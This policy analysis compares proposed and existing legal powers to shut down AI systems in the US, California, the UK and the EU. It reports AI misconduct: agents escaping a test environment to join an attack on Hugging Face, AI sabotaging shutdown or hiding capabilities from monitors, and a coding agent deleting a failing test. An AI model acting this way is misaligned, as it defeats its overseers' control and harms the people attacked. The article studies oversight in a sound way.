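In each case the company decided what to stop, what to leave running and when it was safe enough to resume. This helps in an emergency because the staff who understand the system don't have to persuade an official first. But outsiders could not extend a pause or check that it was complete. Several of these halts followed incidents that had already embarrassed the company, so they are weak evidence of how a developer would respond to an ambiguous warning while a rival was catching up.

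### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House in July. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that it is a knee-jerk reaction to that incident. But the sponsor's copy is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so Lieu's office had drafted the bill before the public knew of OpenAI's role.

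The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. It applies only to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others as a service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would not cover a company that used a dangerous model only internally, or a new company in its first year of sales. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, would have to update these definitions every year and could close such gaps.

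Any of four events would count as a *covered incident*:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The AI hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

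The last event is defined very broadly. A programming agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Read literally, the definition would let officials intervene after many ordinary malfunctions, limited only by the requirement that their orders be "proportionate".

However, events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that a repeat of the Hugging Face attack would not appear to trigger the emergency power. There is some doubt about this, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so lawyers could argue over whether that phrase covers such an attack.

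The bill requires certain shutdown abilities, and the Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed for TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, calls this a graduated response. The list of required abilities does not mention training, so it is unclear whether the rules would apply to a model that misbehaved before it was offered to customers.

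Before issuing an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred". An imminent danger would not be enough, but officials could act before anyone was hurt if the AI had already hidden something or resisted a shutdown.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, although Lieu and his colleagues had asked Lutnick about that in June.

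The Secretary could impose fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In an emergency, the provision letting the Attorney General ask a federal court to intervene would be more useful.

The reporting deadline is the bill's weakest point as an emergency measure, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so under this rule its report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended.

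### Other proposals, and one power in force

John Kennedy, a Republican senator, proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that one objection can block. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reports that Rand Paul objected and proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Paul's objection blocked the bill without a vote on its substance.

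Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley had a separate AI safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the three Senate bills. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported that Congress had almost lost its chance to act before the November elections. In late October, Colgan and colleagues still treated a federal shutdown law as a proposal. Bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

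California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to shut them down fully, including during training. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to be able to shut down a customer's machines. The state attorney general could have gone to court to enforce these duties. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* calls the bill the most direct attempt to legislate kill switches that a government could use, although private companies would have controlled the switches. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

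On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order directing state agencies to study how California could persuade or require developers to build shutdown mechanisms, according to the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026). The study requirement does not give anyone the power to stop an AI system.

In the United Kingdom, a proposed amendment concerns the shutdown of data centres. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no government bill on the most advanced AI.

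Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first open a formal dialogue with the provider, which would take far too long in most emergencies. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

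The AI Act also requires high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, to have a stop button that lets the people overseeing them halt them safely. A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

### A dangerous run at two in the morning

A slightly changed version of Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case tests these texts. A firm with $80 million a year in AI revenue has licensed a model, adapted it and installed it on machines in a leased data centre. At 2 a.m., a hospital's security staff trace an attack to the data centre. Nobody at the firm answers the phone, and the data centre's operator refuses to disconnect a paying customer without a court order.

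Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would have no one to order who is both covered by the law and in control of the AI. The firm earns too little for the law to cover it. The building's operator provides space and electricity but does not operate the AI. The original developer is large enough to be covered but has no control over the adapted copy. Kennedy's bill would not help either, because the developer's emergency button would not be connected to the firm's machines.

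Export controls would hardly help either. The Commerce Department could forbid the firm to give foreigners access, but an agent can keep attacking an American hospital without any foreign users. SB 1047 might have helped, since it would have required some operators to have a shutdown switch for each customer who rented enough computing power to train a very large model. But running an adapted model takes much less computing power than that.

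The British approach fits the case best, because a power over data centres could bind the operator who is refusing to stop the system. How useful it would be at 2 a.m. would depend on who could sign the order and whether the police could enforce it before morning.

| Law or proposal | Who decides on a stop | Would it stop the run in the leased data centre? | Would it reach a quantum processor? | Status |
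|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control law | Secretary of Commerce | No, it could only restrict exports and foreigners' access | Yes, but only exports | In force; June order withdrawn |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | No, it covers neither the firm nor the building | Only as part of a covered AI system | Introduced July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | No | No | Blocked from quick passage in September 2026 |
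| California's SB 1047 | The developer or cluster operator; a court could intervene | Only if the firm had rented far more computing power | No | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's executive order | Nobody yet | No | No | Signed September 2026; orders a study |
| UK amendment | Government | Possibly | Possibly, if the building counts as a data centre | Proposed |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | No, it acts on providers and too slowly | No | Power in force since August 2026 |

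American officials would therefore have to go to court, as Colgan and colleagues expect. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without first hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The hospital could ask for one under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law that prosecutors used against Robert Morris. It would still need evidence identifying the right machines, a lawyer available immediately, and an order that bound the building's operator as well as the firm.

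A more direct remedy would be to legally require building operators to disconnect a customer when an authorised official asks, and to protect them from lawsuits if they do so in good faith. The operator in this case is behaving sensibly, since if it acted on a stranger's telephone call, it could lose the customer and perhaps be successfully sued.

### Whether these laws reach quantum processors

Almost none of these texts would let anyone stop a quantum computation that did not involve AI. SB 1047 measured a model's size by the number of ordinary arithmetic operations used in training, which do not include quantum gates. The EU's rules concern AI models on the market. Neither would cover a large quantum computer breaking encryption.

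The AI Kill Switch Act defines "artificial intelligence system" more widely, to include hardware that operates autonomously by using AI. A quantum processor controlled by an AI agent might qualify if the system as a whole had cost enough to develop. But the Secretary would address the order to the AI company. If the agent had rented the processor over the internet, stopping the agent would not cancel the jobs it had already submitted, and the company running the processor would have no duty to act.

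Export-control law is the only law that already applies to quantum processors by name. The US Commerce Department added certain quantum computers to its control list in September 2024. The controls restrict who may receive a machine or its technology, so an American company could run a dangerous program on its own processor in the United States without needing a licence.

### The case for government authority

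A company that halts its own system bears most of the losses, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. It also worries about falling behind its rivals. Kennedy proposes leaving the shutdown switch with developers. This would mean trusting firms that are racing each other to build stronger models, as Világgazdaság points out. OpenAI's staff had a warning two weeks before the Hugging Face attack and let the test continue.

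The companies can reply that they know their systems best and have repeatedly stopped them without orders. That is a good reason to let their staff act first, but not to rely on them alone, because a company may be mistaken or impossible to reach. A government could also combine reports from several victims, none of whom would see the whole attack.

A second argument for a new law is that the US government can already stop AI systems, so rejecting the law would leave officials to improvise with old ones. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that officials can treat an advanced model as a national-security asset but have no coherent rules about when to do so, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic objected to the June order but agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair process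 based on technical facts.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have permitted the June order, since a method of bypassing safeguards is not a covered incident. But the bill would not repeal the Commerce Department's export powers, so an official who could not meet the bill's conditions might send another is-informed letter. A law meant to restrain emergency powers would also have to limit these letters.

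### Mistakes, abuse and disruption

Officials may stop the wrong system, or stop one system for a danger that others share. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June order did little for security because many weaker models could do the same things. Officials will make such mistakes, so it matters how fast they can correct them.

Suppose a shutdown costs $20 million a day and the feared incident would do $2 billion of damage. An appeal under the AI Kill Switch Act should produce an answer within seven days of the order. If officials clear a false alarm by then, the mistake costs $140 million, and a stop that would certainly prevent the incident is worthwhile when the chance of the incident exceeds 7%. If clearing it takes 18 days, as in June, the mistake costs $360 million and the chance has to exceed 18%. Faster review therefore justifies earlier stops. A bill under which an appeal fails if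 the official doesn't respond loses part of this benefit.

Abuse of shutdown powers is harder to correct. An official could threaten a shutdown to punish a company or to obtain concessions on other matters. In June, Anthropic promised more than a fix for the reported weakness, including earlier government access to future models. The company may have wanted that cooperation anyway, but it negotiated while its newest products were offline.

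Courts offer some protection. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of possible limits on AI research and release, finds that a government approval system may raise questions of procedural due process, the right to fair treatment before the state takes something away. That right does not always require a hearing first. In 1908, the US Supreme Court allowed Chicago officials to seize spoiled poultry immediately and let the owner sue afterwards. An AI shutdown could follow the same pattern, but judges would need evidence to review. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts companies' submissions from public-records laws, so journalists and rival experts would find it hard to check the government's reasons.

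A shutdown can also harm people who depend on the model. A commentary in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, argues that a mandatory switch would build a point of failure into banking, power and water systems. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The June order was a mild example. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, companies whose software used Fable 5 faced interruptions, particularly if the software automatically adopted Anthropic's latest model. Customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, but some would first have had to check contracts and repeat their own tests.

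This is a reason to prepare substitutes rather than to go without a shutdown switch. A water company that cannot operate without one particular AI model already has a dangerous weakness, because an ordinary software fault could also take the model offline. The House bill partly addresses this weakness by having the Secretary consider such substitutes.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Reason that the government would be "very unlikely" to resolve an intrusion immediately with such a law. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His first point is persuasive for an attack that lasts only hours, because the Secretary would first need a report, an investigation and two consultations. An order could still help with slower incidents, or when a company wanted to restart a system too early.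 His second concern applies to any minimum standard, but regular shutdown drills would make it harder for a company to comply only on paper.

Some security specialists would put the switch closer to the user. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* discusses whether the vendor or the customer's technology chief should decide to stop an agent that is part of a company's software. Jason Rebholz, who runs a firm that monitors agents, calls a universal switch nearly impossible and advises companies to control the agents they run and keep other people's agents out. A hospital can follow that advice now, without any new law. This would protect the hospital's own machines but would not shut down an agent attacking from someone else's.

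*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers have left unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Authority could depend on how long the halt lasts. An engineer on call could stop a job for an hour on suspicion alone, a senior manager could extend the halt for a day, and an official could order a longer one on stated evidence. The official's order would expire automatically on a set date, and a judge would be available to review it. Longer halts would need more justification, but staff could stop a program immediately without waiting for a cabinet secretary.
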